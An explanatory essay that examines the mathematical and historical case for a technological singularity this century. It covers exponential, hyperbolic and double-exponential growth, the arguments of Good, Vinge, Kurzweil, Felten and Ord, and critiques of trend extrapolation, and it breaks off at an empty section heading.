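# Can accelerating change justify predicting a technological singularity this century?

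## What the prediction claims and what "singularity" means

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technology transforms human affairs faster or further than people can follow. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and their proposed dates run from the late twentieth century to 2045. Most versions lean on accelerating change, the claim that the rate of technological or social change itself rises over time. The argument for a singularity this century has four steps:

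1. Change has accelerated over the long run.
2. The acceleration will continue.
3. A curve that keeps accelerating reaches a break, past which life cannot go on as before.
4. The break falls before 2100.

As it stands, the argument is not valid, because continued acceleration does not by itself produce a break. Some accelerating curves go to infinity at a definite date, but others rise forever and are still finite on every date. A defender of the prediction has to say which kind of curve the world is on, or define "break" as something other than infinity.

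People disagree about different steps of the argument. Forecasters who extrapolate from computing accept that change has accelerated and will keep accelerating. They predict a break this century, but by a break they mean a change too large for people to absorb. Researchers who fit curves to world population and output can take the break literally, since some of their equations reach infinity. Those who see history as a series of S-shaped curves accept the past acceleration but deny that it will continue. A statistical objection applies to an earlier step. If the historical data are too poor to show which curve the past followed, nobody can use them to predict a break or its date. Other writers argue from the mechanics of AI research. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, that loop would give the acceleration a cause, and the case would no longer depend on the long historical record.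 People also disagree about whether, if all four steps hold, anyone could then say anything useful about the near future.

### The shapes of growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases over a set period, usually a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. Growth is exponential when the percentage rate is constant, which keeps the doubling time constant too. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives examples of exponential growth that differ only in speed. A bank account that earns 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows at 3% a year doubles in about 23. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles every 18 months, capacity grows about 60% a year.

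"Accelerating" change can mean that each period adds more than the last, or that the percentage growth rate is rising. Exponential growth accelerates in the first sense but not the second, because its percentage rate is constant. Growth is faster than exponential only when that rate rises.

Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential, because its percentage growth rate rises without limit and its doubling times shrink towards zero. A logistic curve looks almost the same as an exponential early on, but its growth then slows and it levels off at a ceiling, forming an S shape.

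The table shows a quantity that starts at 1. In the middle column, it doubles every 10 years. In the right-hand column, the first doubling takes 10 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

| Value reached | Year reached, with a constant doubling time | Year reached, with doubling times that halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
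| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 32 | 50 | 19.4 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 |

The intervals 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 20 years, so the quantity in the right-hand column passes any given number before year 20, and the equation has no finite value at year 20. Such a date is called a finite-time singularity, written t*. With the constant doubling time, the quantity has only reached 4 by then. Yet both quantities equal 2 at year 10, so a person who had watched only the first decade would have had little reason to suspect that they would grow differently afterward.

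A growing quantity reaches infinity at a finite date t* only if its doubling times shrink fast enough. In double-exponential growth, the logarithm of the quantity grows exponentially. Its doubling times shrink, and it eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date.

Felten doubts that any of this applies to machine intelligence. He knows of no theoretical reason to expect a literal infinity, and he holds that almost nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed the second claim in a comment under the Princeton CITP post. He pointed out that world population once grew at 0.001% a year, later at 0.01%, then at 0.1% and then at 1%, so its doubling time fell from roughly 70,000 years to 70. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever, but asked whether they still have room to reach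 10% or 100% a year. He thought most people would count that as a singularity, even though such growth is finite.

### Three senses and where they came from

Writers use "singularity" in at least three senses. It can mean a literal infinity in an equation, the t* in the table. It can mean a horizon past which people cannot predict. Or it can mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors and so cause rapid growth in machine capability.

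The earliest of the standard texts is Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. His account includes no date or growth curve and does not mention thinking machines. It is unclear which of them chose the word "singularity", because Ulam puts quotation marks around von Neumann's nearby remark that humanity might one day lose interest in science, but not around this one.

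Later writers attributed more to von Neumann than Ulam's report did. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, took the term to be von Neumann's own. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, quoted Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's words and read into it the idea that human progress is exponential, which Ulam had not written. Von Neumann himself argued something different in *Can we survive technology*, a 1955 essay in Fortune. He wrote that the accelerating industrial revolution had stayed safe from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth by spreading over ever more territory, and that it had now run out of room. He added that the limit was not on technological progress itself. Of the three senses, the horizon sense fits Ulam's sentence best.

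The idea of an intelligence explosion has a separate origin in the work of the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) imagined engineers who had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, they could probably build one to match a human baby, and for a little more, one to match the baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that stage he expected "an explosive development in science". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave a more rigorous version, which others still cite. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

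Good argued from a feedback loop, not from the history of technology, and the loop would work the same way if earlier progress had been slow and steady. He also touched on the horizon, asking who he was to guess what design principles the later machines would devise. In a passage that Vinge quotes, he judged it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century, which proved wrong.

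Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, combined the idea of an intelligence explosion with that of a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and called the result the technological singularity. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended largely on hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades, and from that trend he forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because a critic had remarked that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended as of October 2026.

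Vinge expected Good's loop to follow, with each generation of minds producing a more intelligent one in less time. He called the event a singularity because at that point "our old models must be discarded". He did not think acceleration alone would qualify, because superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Without it, he foresaw only a surplus of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. If nobody managed to automate design work, he expected hardware improvement to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, and people would probably remember a golden age that was also the end of progress.

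In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) explained the name with two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regular property fails, though he noted that nothing has to become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know.

Kurzweil, an inventor, popularized the word and shifted the emphasis back to the trend. His singularity is a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He explains the mathematical term with the function y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. The right-hand column of the table behaves this way, with x as the time left until year 20. But the curves he projects for technology are exponential or double-exponential, and he says that the growth rates "will still be finite", though the curves will look vertical to people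 without enhanced minds.

The technology writer Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that no point on an exponential curve is special. On an ordinary chart, the steep part always sits at the right-hand edge. If the chart is extended by ten years, that part flattens out and a new steep part appears. Someone who had drawn the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was due that year. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but wrote that he had never meant a point of infinity. His metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the surface that outsiders have difficulty seeing past, where densities are large but finite. He gave the early internet as an example. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, a few thousand scientists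 noticed, whereas the same doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed ordinary life.

The reply answers Kelly, but if the break lies in the consequences and not in the curve, the curve cannot supply its date. Dating it requires a separate judgement about how much computing it takes to upend society. Kurzweil's date of 2045 appears to rest on such a judgement. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his reasoning, the date combines an extrapolation of hardware with a guess at the amount of computation needed for a large disruption.

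### Why evidence for one sense need not support another

Suppose a researcher fits an equation to two thousand years of population figures, and it goes to infinity at a date t* in the middle of this century. That would not show whether machines can design better machines, or that anything unusual will happen at t*. Population cannot be infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before t*, possibly because growth slows down.

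An intelligence explosion does not require capability to become infinite. Muehlhauser (2012) requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Machine capability could reach that level along a logistic curve if the curve's ceiling were far enough above human ability. The transition need not be sudden, either. Vinge's talk distinguished a "soft takeoff", which takes years and whose starting point people may dispute, from a "hard takeoff", which might last less than 100 hours. He counted both as the Singularity. Felten's case against a literal infinity therefore does not refute Good's argument, and Felten treated that case as only a first step.

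The horizon is the least precise of the three. Forecasts can fail because technology is changing fast, but also because of a war or political upheaval, so a run of failed forecasts is weak evidence about machines. An intelligence explosion also doesn't settle how much people could foresee. Vinge expected it to make the old models unusable, while Kurzweil maintains that people can still reason meaningfully about the world after it.

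Evidence about computers also bears differently on the different senses of "singularity". Decades of steady doubling in computing power support an exponential curve, which does not reach infinity at any finite date t*. The same record matters a good deal to Good's argument if machine designers lacked hardware, but rather little if they lacked an understanding of how to write the software. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that the singularity was under way and described it as one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. His statement is coherent so long as he did not mean an infinity. The exponential curve does not establish whether the statement is true, because that depends on which of the other senses he had in mind.

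## When super-exponential growth reaches infinity in finite time

A quantity can reach infinity at a finite date only if its growth feeds on its own size strongly enough. Economists usually express that feedback with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the quantity, dA/dt is its gain per year at a given moment, and k is a positive constant that sets the overall speed. The growth exponent r sets how much the yearly gain depends on A. When A doubles, the gain stays the same if r = 0, doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found this equation or close variants in models of knowledge, population, cities and computing. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also starts from this equation, using A for the capability of an AI system. He then asks how much of the equation's behaviour depends on the choice of a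 power of A.

### Solving the equation

We can solve the equation by moving everything that involves A to one side and everything that involves time to the other, which gives A^(−r) dA = k dt. We then integrate both sides from the start, when the quantity is A0, to time t.

If r = 1, the result is A = A0·e^(kt). This is exponential growth at the constant rate k, so A is finite on every date.

For any other r, the result is

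A^(1−r) = A0^(1−r) + (1−r)kt

If r is below 1, the right-hand side rises steadily and A grows as a power of time, linearly if r = 0 and as the square of time if r = ½. A never stops growing, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero, so any exponential eventually overtakes A.

If r is above 1, then 1 − r is negative, and the right-hand side falls by a fixed amount each year. The left-hand side is now one over a power of A, so A must rise without limit as that side approaches zero. It gets there when (r−1)kt equals A0^(1−r), which gives the date of the singularity:

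t* = A0^(1−r) / (k(r−1))

In terms of t*, the solution is A = A0 / (1 − t/t*)^(1/(r−1)). This is hyperbolic growth, in which the quantity is inversely proportional to a power of the time left until t*.

The table applies these formulas to a quantity that starts at A0 = 1 with k = 0.03, so its current growth rate is 3% a year in every row.

| r | A after t years | Value after 30 years | Years until t* |
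|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.03t | 1.9 | never |
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.015t)² | 2.1 | never |
| 1 | e^(0.03t) | 2.5 | never |
| 1.1 | 1 / (1 − 0.003t)^10 | 2.6 | 333 |
| 1.5 | 1 / (1 − 0.015t)² | 3.3 | 67 |
| 2 | 1 / (1 − 0.03t) | 10 | 33 |

The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked through the same pattern and was surprised that an exponent of 2 was already enough to produce a singularity. He wrote the exponent as 1 + 1/n and set k to 1, which puts the singularity at t = n. As n grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the singularity comes later, but it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

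If growth is 3% now, t* falls before 2100 only if the exponent r is above about 1.45, not just above 1. That date is a little over 73 years from October 2026. An exponent of 1.5 puts the singularity in about 2093, and an exponent of 1.4 puts it in about 2110. The date is far more sensitive to r when r is closer to 1, and raising r from 1.1 to 1.2 brings the singularity forward by 167 years.

The date also depends on the present growth rate, g = kA0^(r−1). Written in terms of g, the formula is t* = 1/(g(r−1)), which no longer includes the size of A. If the present rate is 2% instead of 3%, a singularity before 2100 requires r above about 1.68, and if it is 4%, above about 1.34. Predicting a date from this equation therefore requires a good estimate of r as well as evidence that it exceeds 1.

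### Adding up the doubling times

Doubling times give the same answer without calculus. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction, 2^(1−r), of the time the previous one took. This fraction is one half for r = 2 and about 71% for r = 1.5. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, r is about 1.15.

Suppose the first doubling takes 10 years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time in years is S = 10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + …. Multiplying every term by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term, so S − 0.9S = 10 and S = 100. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take 100 years in total.

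Suppose instead that the nth doubling lasts 10/n years: 10, then 5, then 3.3, then 2.5. These times also shrink towards zero, so the growth is super-exponential, but their sum has no limit. The third and fourth doublings together take more than 5 years, because each lasts at least 2.5. The next four also take more than 5 years, because each lasts at least 1.25, and so do the next eight. This pattern continues forever, so the total time grows without limit, and by any given date the quantity has doubled only finitely many times.

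| Doublings completed | Year, if each is 10% shorter | Year, if the nth lasts 10/n years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 | 15 |
| 5 | 41 | 23 |
| 10 | 65 | 29 |
| 20 | 88 | 36 |
| 50 | 99.5 | 45 |
| 100 | 99.997 | 52 |
| 12,367 | just under 100 | just over 100 |

The quantity in the right-hand column never has a singularity, yet it is the larger of the two from year 10 until the last instant before year 100, by which time it has doubled more than 12,000 times. Whether a curve has a singularity depends on its behavior in the limit, which can be a poor guide to how large it is at any time people care about.

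The rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last comes from the timeline model for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about two years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025. The model projected the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, here 80%. The group gave roughly 40% probability to a curve that started at 15 minutes, first doubled in 4.5 months and then took 10% less time for each further doubling. The infinite series of doubling times sums to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months.

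*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, pointed out that those 45 months do not depend on the starting point. The time horizon could begin at a nanosecond and the threshold for a superhuman programmer could be a trillion years, and the curve would still cross the threshold before the end of 2029. This is because t* depends only on the present speed of growth and the rate at which doublings shorten, not on the current level. titotal accepted that such a curve could serve as an approximation over a short period, and noted that the model switched to a different method once the time horizon passed its threshold. But titotal objected that there are infinitely many super-exponential curves and the forecasters had given little reason to choose this one. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines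 model* said that the main correction made as a result would have moved the forecasters' median date for superhuman coders back by about nine months.

### A general test for a singularity

A power of A is only one guess about how growth feeds on itself. Ord therefore replaces kA^r with an arbitrary function of A:

dA/dt = f(A)

Growth is super-exponential if f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, rises without limit as A rises. To find out whether there is also a singularity, Ord adds up the time the whole climb takes. A small gain dA at speed f(A) takes dA/f(A) years. The time to climb from A0 to infinity is therefore

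t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to infinity

A reaches infinity on that date if this integral converges, meaning it adds up to a finite number, and stays finite on every date if the integral diverges. The test applies only if f(A) stays above zero at every level from A0 upward, since growth would stop at any level where f(A) fell to zero.

For kA^r, the integral converges to t* when r is above 1 and diverges otherwise, which matches the earlier results. So among pure powers of A, every super-exponential curve has a singularity, which may explain why the two ideas are so easy to confuse.

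Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = A log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so the growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. When A is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, log(log A) is only about 5.4. The percentage growth rate of A is also the rate of change of log A, so log A grows at a rate equal to its own size. That makes log A exponential and A double-exponential, with the formula A = A0^(e^t). Doublings that last 10/n years belong to the same family, because after many doublings log A is roughly proportional to n, so the doubling time is roughly proportional to 1/log A.

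Moravec had found that a small change, squaring the logarithmic factor, turns a double exponential into a singularity. The solution of dx/dt = x(1 + log x) is a double exponential, which stays finite at all times, while the solution of dx/dt = x(1 + log x)² goes to infinity at t = 1. If the growth rate is A log A multiplied by log(log A), the result is a triple exponential without a singularity, and each further iterated logarithm adds another exponential level in the same way. All these growth rates increase faster than A but more slowly than A raised to any power above 1.

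Ord concedes that this zone is narrow. If r could take any value, growth would be unlikely to fall within it. He thinks it becomes more plausible when the A and the log A have separate causes. Suppose A counts the AI researchers working on better AI, and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their number, because each benefits a little from what the others find. The total is then proportional to A log A. Kurzweil had used this form for the growth of knowledge in *SingularityisNear Appendix*, the mathematical appendix to his 2005 book, where the logarithm describes a network effect. As Sandberg reports the reasoning, a network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value is proportional to that number times its logarithm. Kurzweil also had a reason to avoid powers above 1, since he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in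 a world of finite matter and energy. That is a good reason to expect a power-law model to fail eventually, but it doesn't establish that growth follows A log A in the meantime. Ord's further argument for taking this kind of growth seriously is that a feedback loop with a minimum time per pass cannot have a singularity at all.

A function f can curve upward everywhere without producing a singularity, and A log A is one example. Adding a small constant or a slight wobble to f usually doesn't change whether a singularity occurs, so long as f stays positive. The outcome depends on f over the whole range up to infinity, where fast growth at high levels can make up for slow growth at low ones. Ord therefore doubts that measurements over a limited range can confirm or exclude a singularity.

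A growth rate can keep rising without the growing quantity ever becoming infinite. Ord imagines an AI measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, growth reaches 120% in the twelfth month, and the measure grows about 310-fold over the year. It is still finite at any date, because only finitely many months have passed and each has multiplied it by a finite number. Someone used to the power-law equation would mistake this for hyperbolic growth, but in continuous form the curve is e^(0.05t²), with t in months.

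Hyperbolic growth would have to speed up much more abruptly. Its percentage growth rate equals 1/((r−1)(t*−t)), so the rate doubles every time the remaining time halves. If a hyperbola's monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% over one month, half the remaining time would have passed, and the hyperbola would reach infinity after one more month.

### What changes with the scale

Many quantities, especially machine intelligence, have no natural unit, so whether they are growing exponentially can depend on the scale chosen to measure them.

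Chess is the standard example. In a Princeton CITP follow-up to the post discussed earlier, Felten plotted the strength of chess programs since the 1980s in Elo points, a rating under which a player with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time. Computing capacity and algorithm performance both grew exponentially over those decades, but the ratings rose in nearly a straight line. Felten suspected that designing better machines might show the same diminishing returns. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional only to its logarithm, it reaches about T log T after time T, which is barely more than a straight line, and there is no explosion. He reported in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that some readers replied that a steady gain in Elo is really an exponential gain in quality.

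Ord explains how both descriptions can be correct. An Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Every 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8. Chess programs have improved linearly in Elo, and therefore exponentially in strength. Ord leaves open whether either scale is the right one. This dependence on scale weakens Felten's example, because its diminishing returns come partly from the choice of Elo. It doesn't refute his broader suspicion about designing machines, for which there is no agreed scale. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes a similar point about two popular charts of AI progress. One looks like a straight line and the other curves upward, but the essay describes them as essentially the same picture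 with a different vertical axis.

Taking a logarithm can remove super-exponential growth. The logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, and the logarithm of that is a straight line. The curve e^(0.05t²) from the monthly example becomes 0.05t², which grows more slowly than any increasing exponential. So a statement that AI progress is "faster than exponential" means little unless we know what quantity is plotted.

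Taking the logarithm of a quantity does not remove a singularity. If the quantity passes every finite number before t*, so does its logarithm, because a number's logarithm grows without limit as the number does. Ord concludes that someone looking only for a singularity need not choose between a measure and its logarithm.

This is less useful than it sounds, because a quantity can still reach infinity after a change of scale without growing dramatically beforehand. Take the quantity in the first table with r = 2, which reaches infinity in 33 years. It is 33 times its starting value one year before t*, and about a billion times its starting value one second before. On a logarithmic scale, those values are 3.5 and 21. The quantity reaches infinity on the same date on both scales, but someone watching the logarithm would see nothing dramatic even one second before.

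Some changes of scale do remove a singularity. Ord gives the example of the average time a machine runs between mistakes. If that time goes to infinity at t*, the machine's accuracy on the same tasks reaches 100%, which is impressive but not impossible. He compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, which had an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came only from the coordinates. He thinks the time horizon of AI systems behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes. Anyone who predicts a singularity from a fitted t* therefore has to defend both the curve and the claim that infinity on that scale would mean something extraordinary in the world.

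### Does anything real grow this way?

If Felten is right that almost nothing real grows super-exponentially, these equations apply to very little. He added that even "ordinary" super-exponential growth does not produce a literal singularity, and the A log A case is an example. But in his next post for Princeton CITP, he treated faster-than-exponential growth as ruled out, which is too strong. Christiano had already objected by pointing to the history of population growth, and there are other possible counterexamples.

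Some of them come from financial markets. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* describes a model of market bubbles in which prices rise faster than exponentially and oscillate at an increasing rate. When its developers tested it on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, from 1950 to 2008, it identified the bubbles that ended in October 1987, October 1997, August 1998 and early 2000. But Foresight Institute partly agrees with Felten. It holds that nearly every self-driven growth mechanism is exponential, and that the exceptions have outside causes, as when investors enter a market because others are doing so. Growth also looks super-exponential while it switches from one exponential to a faster one, even though neither phase is super-exponential.

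Sandberg describes a model of city growth in which the mechanism is internal. Wealth and innovation rise faster than population, with an exponent above 1, and the equation goes to infinity at a finite date if resources do not run out. The researchers who built the model did not believe any city would reach that point. They expected a shortage of resources to reverse growth unless some innovation lifted the limit and started a new cycle, and they calculated that each cycle would have to be shorter than the one before. Bubbles and cities both suggest that super-exponential growth occurs but tends to end badly or change form well before infinity.

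In response to the objection, Ord says he is not sure that anyone in the field believes the quantity will really become infinite. Modellers expect the equation to fail before t*, much as an exponential fails near a ceiling. They turn exponential growth into logistic growth by subtracting a term that is tiny at first but large later. The equation becomes dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, and A levels off at K. The same correction works for super-exponential growth. Until the correction matters, the uncorrected equation may fit better than any equally simple alternative. Because a hyperbola rises so steeply, a fit over a short time can cover an enormous range of values.

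Some economists have instead chosen equations that cannot reach infinity. Sandberg quotes two conditions that one pair of papers imposed on the growth of knowledge, which are that it must not become infinite at a finite date in the future and must not have been zero at a finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 breaks the first condition. An exponent below 1 breaks the second; the quantity in the first table with r = 0.5 would have been zero 67 years ago. Only r = 1, which gives exponential growth, meets both. Sandberg considers it unwarranted to demand that so simplified a model hold for all time. He would judge a model by how well it fits the past and present, and would read its singularity as a sign that something else takes over near that date. That seems right, so a model isn't necessarily wrong because it contains an infinity, but this is no reason to believe that any particular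 model fits.

A ceiling also changes what a forecaster can do with t*. Suppose growth follows the equation with r = 2 and a singularity 33 years away, until a ceiling stops it. If the ceiling is a thousand times the present value, the uncorrected curve reaches it only 12 days before t*, so t* is an excellent guide to when the upheaval comes. If the ceiling is three times the present value, the uncorrected curve reaches it 11 years before t*, and the correction would bend the curve well before that. The date is informative only if the ceiling is far above the present value, and the equation doesn't specify how high the ceiling is.

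For that reason, it may be better to ask when growth would pass a large but finite rate, as Christiano did with his thresholds of 10% and 100% a year. The table shows when this would happen for quantities now growing at 3% a year. The second row uses Moravec's version of the double exponential, multiplied by 0.03.

| Growth equation | Years until 10% a year | Years until 100% a year | Years until infinity |
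|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | never | never | never |
| 0.03·A(1 + log A) | 40 | 117 | never |
| r = 1.1 | 233 | 323 | 333 |
| r = 1.5 | 47 | 65 | 67 |
| r = 2 | 23 | 32 | 33 |

The double exponential has no singularity, but its growth rate passes 10% a year before that of the r = 1.5 curve, and almost two centuries before that of the r = 1.1 curve. By year 100 it has reached about 190 million times its starting value, while the r = 1.1 curve, which does have a singularity, has reached only 35 times its own. If growth of 10% a year counts as a break, a double exponential would be enough to put one in this century.

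## The case from exponential trends in technology

Kurzweil made the best-known prediction of a singularity this century. It assumes only that computing power will keep doubling and that machines will match people once it reaches a certain level. His argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts from the claim that evolutionary processes speed up because they use the most capable methods of one stage to create the next. He counted technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He also argued that as a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, which raises its growth rate. He called this pattern the law of accelerating returns.

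Kurzweil's main evidence was the price of computation. For 49 well-known calculators and computers across the twentieth century, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. The machines used five successive technologies, which he called paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of these. Kurzweil accepted that progress within each paradigm follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, but a new paradigm had replaced the old one each time. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

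Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but Kurzweil's data on computer speed per dollar curved upward. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote. He concluded that the growth was double-exponential.

Kurzweil explained the curve with a model in which computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and W grows at a rate proportional to V. This loop gives ordinary exponential growth. He then let spending on computers grow exponentially too, and made the growth of W proportional to spending times V. The percentage growth rate of W now rises exponentially, so W grows double-exponentially. The 2001 essay mistakenly gives a solution that grows only like e^(t²). *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix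 to *The Singularity Is Near*, gives a true double exponential.

Much of what the model is meant to explain is built into its assumptions. If V rose as W to the power 1.1, instead of in strict proportion to W, growth would reach a singularity in finite time even with constant spending. With a power of 0.9, growth would be slower than exponential. Kurzweil defended strict proportion as conservative, since innovations tend to multiply one another's effects, but he did not derive it. The second level of growth depends on rising spending on computers, and if that spending levelled off, the model would go back to a constant doubling time.

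### A threshold at a computable date

To get dates from the curve, Kurzweil estimated the computing capacity of the human brain. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. From his curve, he predicted that this much computation would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. Around 2049, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of ten billion brains, his figure for the whole human race.

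Kurzweil predicts the singularity for 2045, a date he repeated in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, along with 2029 for human-level AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created. Figures in the 2005 appendix give a number of that size. The world was already spending about a trillion dollars a year on computation, and he projected that in 2049 $1,000 would buy computation equivalent to the whole human race. At that price, the same annual spending would buy the equivalent of a billion human races, and growth in spending would bring the date forward.

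The argument is at its best when it drops the billionfold gain and asks only when machines will have enough computing power to match a person. If the doubling time is a constant T, the wait is

T × log₂(threshold / present capacity)

The predicted date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about the threshold and still get a useful date. Suppose the doubling time is 1.5 years and matching the brain takes a thousand times as much computation as expected. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024, which delays the date by about 15 years. A millionfold underestimate would delay it by about 30 years.

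Kurzweil made the same point about his own estimate. The 2005 appendix, for example, puts the computation needed to reproduce what each region of the brain does at 10^16 calculations per second. Simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19, a thousand times as much. On his double-exponential curve, $1,000 buys the larger amount less than nine years after the smaller one, because by then each doubling takes under a year.

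Errors in the doubling time matter much more, because the wait is directly proportional to it.

| Doubling time | Wait for a millionfold increase | Extra wait if the threshold is 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 years | 30 years | 15 years |
| 2.5 years | 50 years | 25 years |
| 4 years | 80 years | 40 years |

In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil said that the computation a dollar buys had grown a billionfold since he was a student and would grow a billionfold again in the next 25 years. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, so his forecast requires one every ten months. If each doubling took 2.5 years, the same increase would take 75 years.

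So the argument depends heavily on the trend continuing at close to its past speed. There is some support for trusting such trends. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, accepted in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that exponential trends in technology are surprisingly common, and that they give reason to question the habit of ignoring futures that sound absurd. Kurzweil's own example was the effort to sequence the human genome. Critics had pointed out that it would take thousands of years at the speed available when it began, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

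### Is the trend exponential?

Kurzweil chose famous machines, and a different selection might have given a different curve. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran a more careful test on data that Koh and Magee had collected. The data cover six measures: storage per unit of volume, transmission speed, calculations per second, and a version of each that takes cost into account. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues used only record-setting machines, so that gaps in the data on ordinary machines would not matter.

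They fitted a family of curves whose shape depends on one parameter, λ. In the previous section's notation, the growth exponent r is 1 − λ, so a negative λ means a finite-time singularity. They also allowed for the fact that errors at nearby dates tend to be similar, which an ordinary straight-line fit ignores. In all six series λ was negative and statistically significant, which meant that doubling times had been shrinking, so they rejected constant exponential growth.

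This confirms the pattern Kurzweil saw in his chart, but it does not establish his explanation. Nagy and colleagues then compared the hyperbola with a double exponential and with a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break. They scored each curve with a formula that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The hyperbola lost to the joined exponentials on five of the six measures and beat the double exponential on four, but the differences were too small to rank the three. The researchers considered the estimated singularity dates meaningless because their error margins were so wide.

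The curves nearly coincide over the historical period but diverge widely afterwards. If growth stepped up only once, in the mid-twentieth century, there is no reason to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. Whether it does makes little difference to the date of a nearby threshold, but more to that of a distant one. Suppose the growth rate on Kurzweil's curve had stopped rising in 2000, when the doubling time was about 1.2 years. Then $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in about 2026, only three years later than he forecast. It would buy 10^26, his 2005 figure for the human race, in about 2066 instead of 2049.

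Nagy and colleagues warned that a curve fitted to past performance may not predict the future. In a follow-up, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), they found that technological progress is forecastable, with errors that grow as the forecast reaches further ahead. This supports extrapolating hardware trends over a decade or two more strongly than it supports a singularity date 40 years away.

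### From computing power to upheaval

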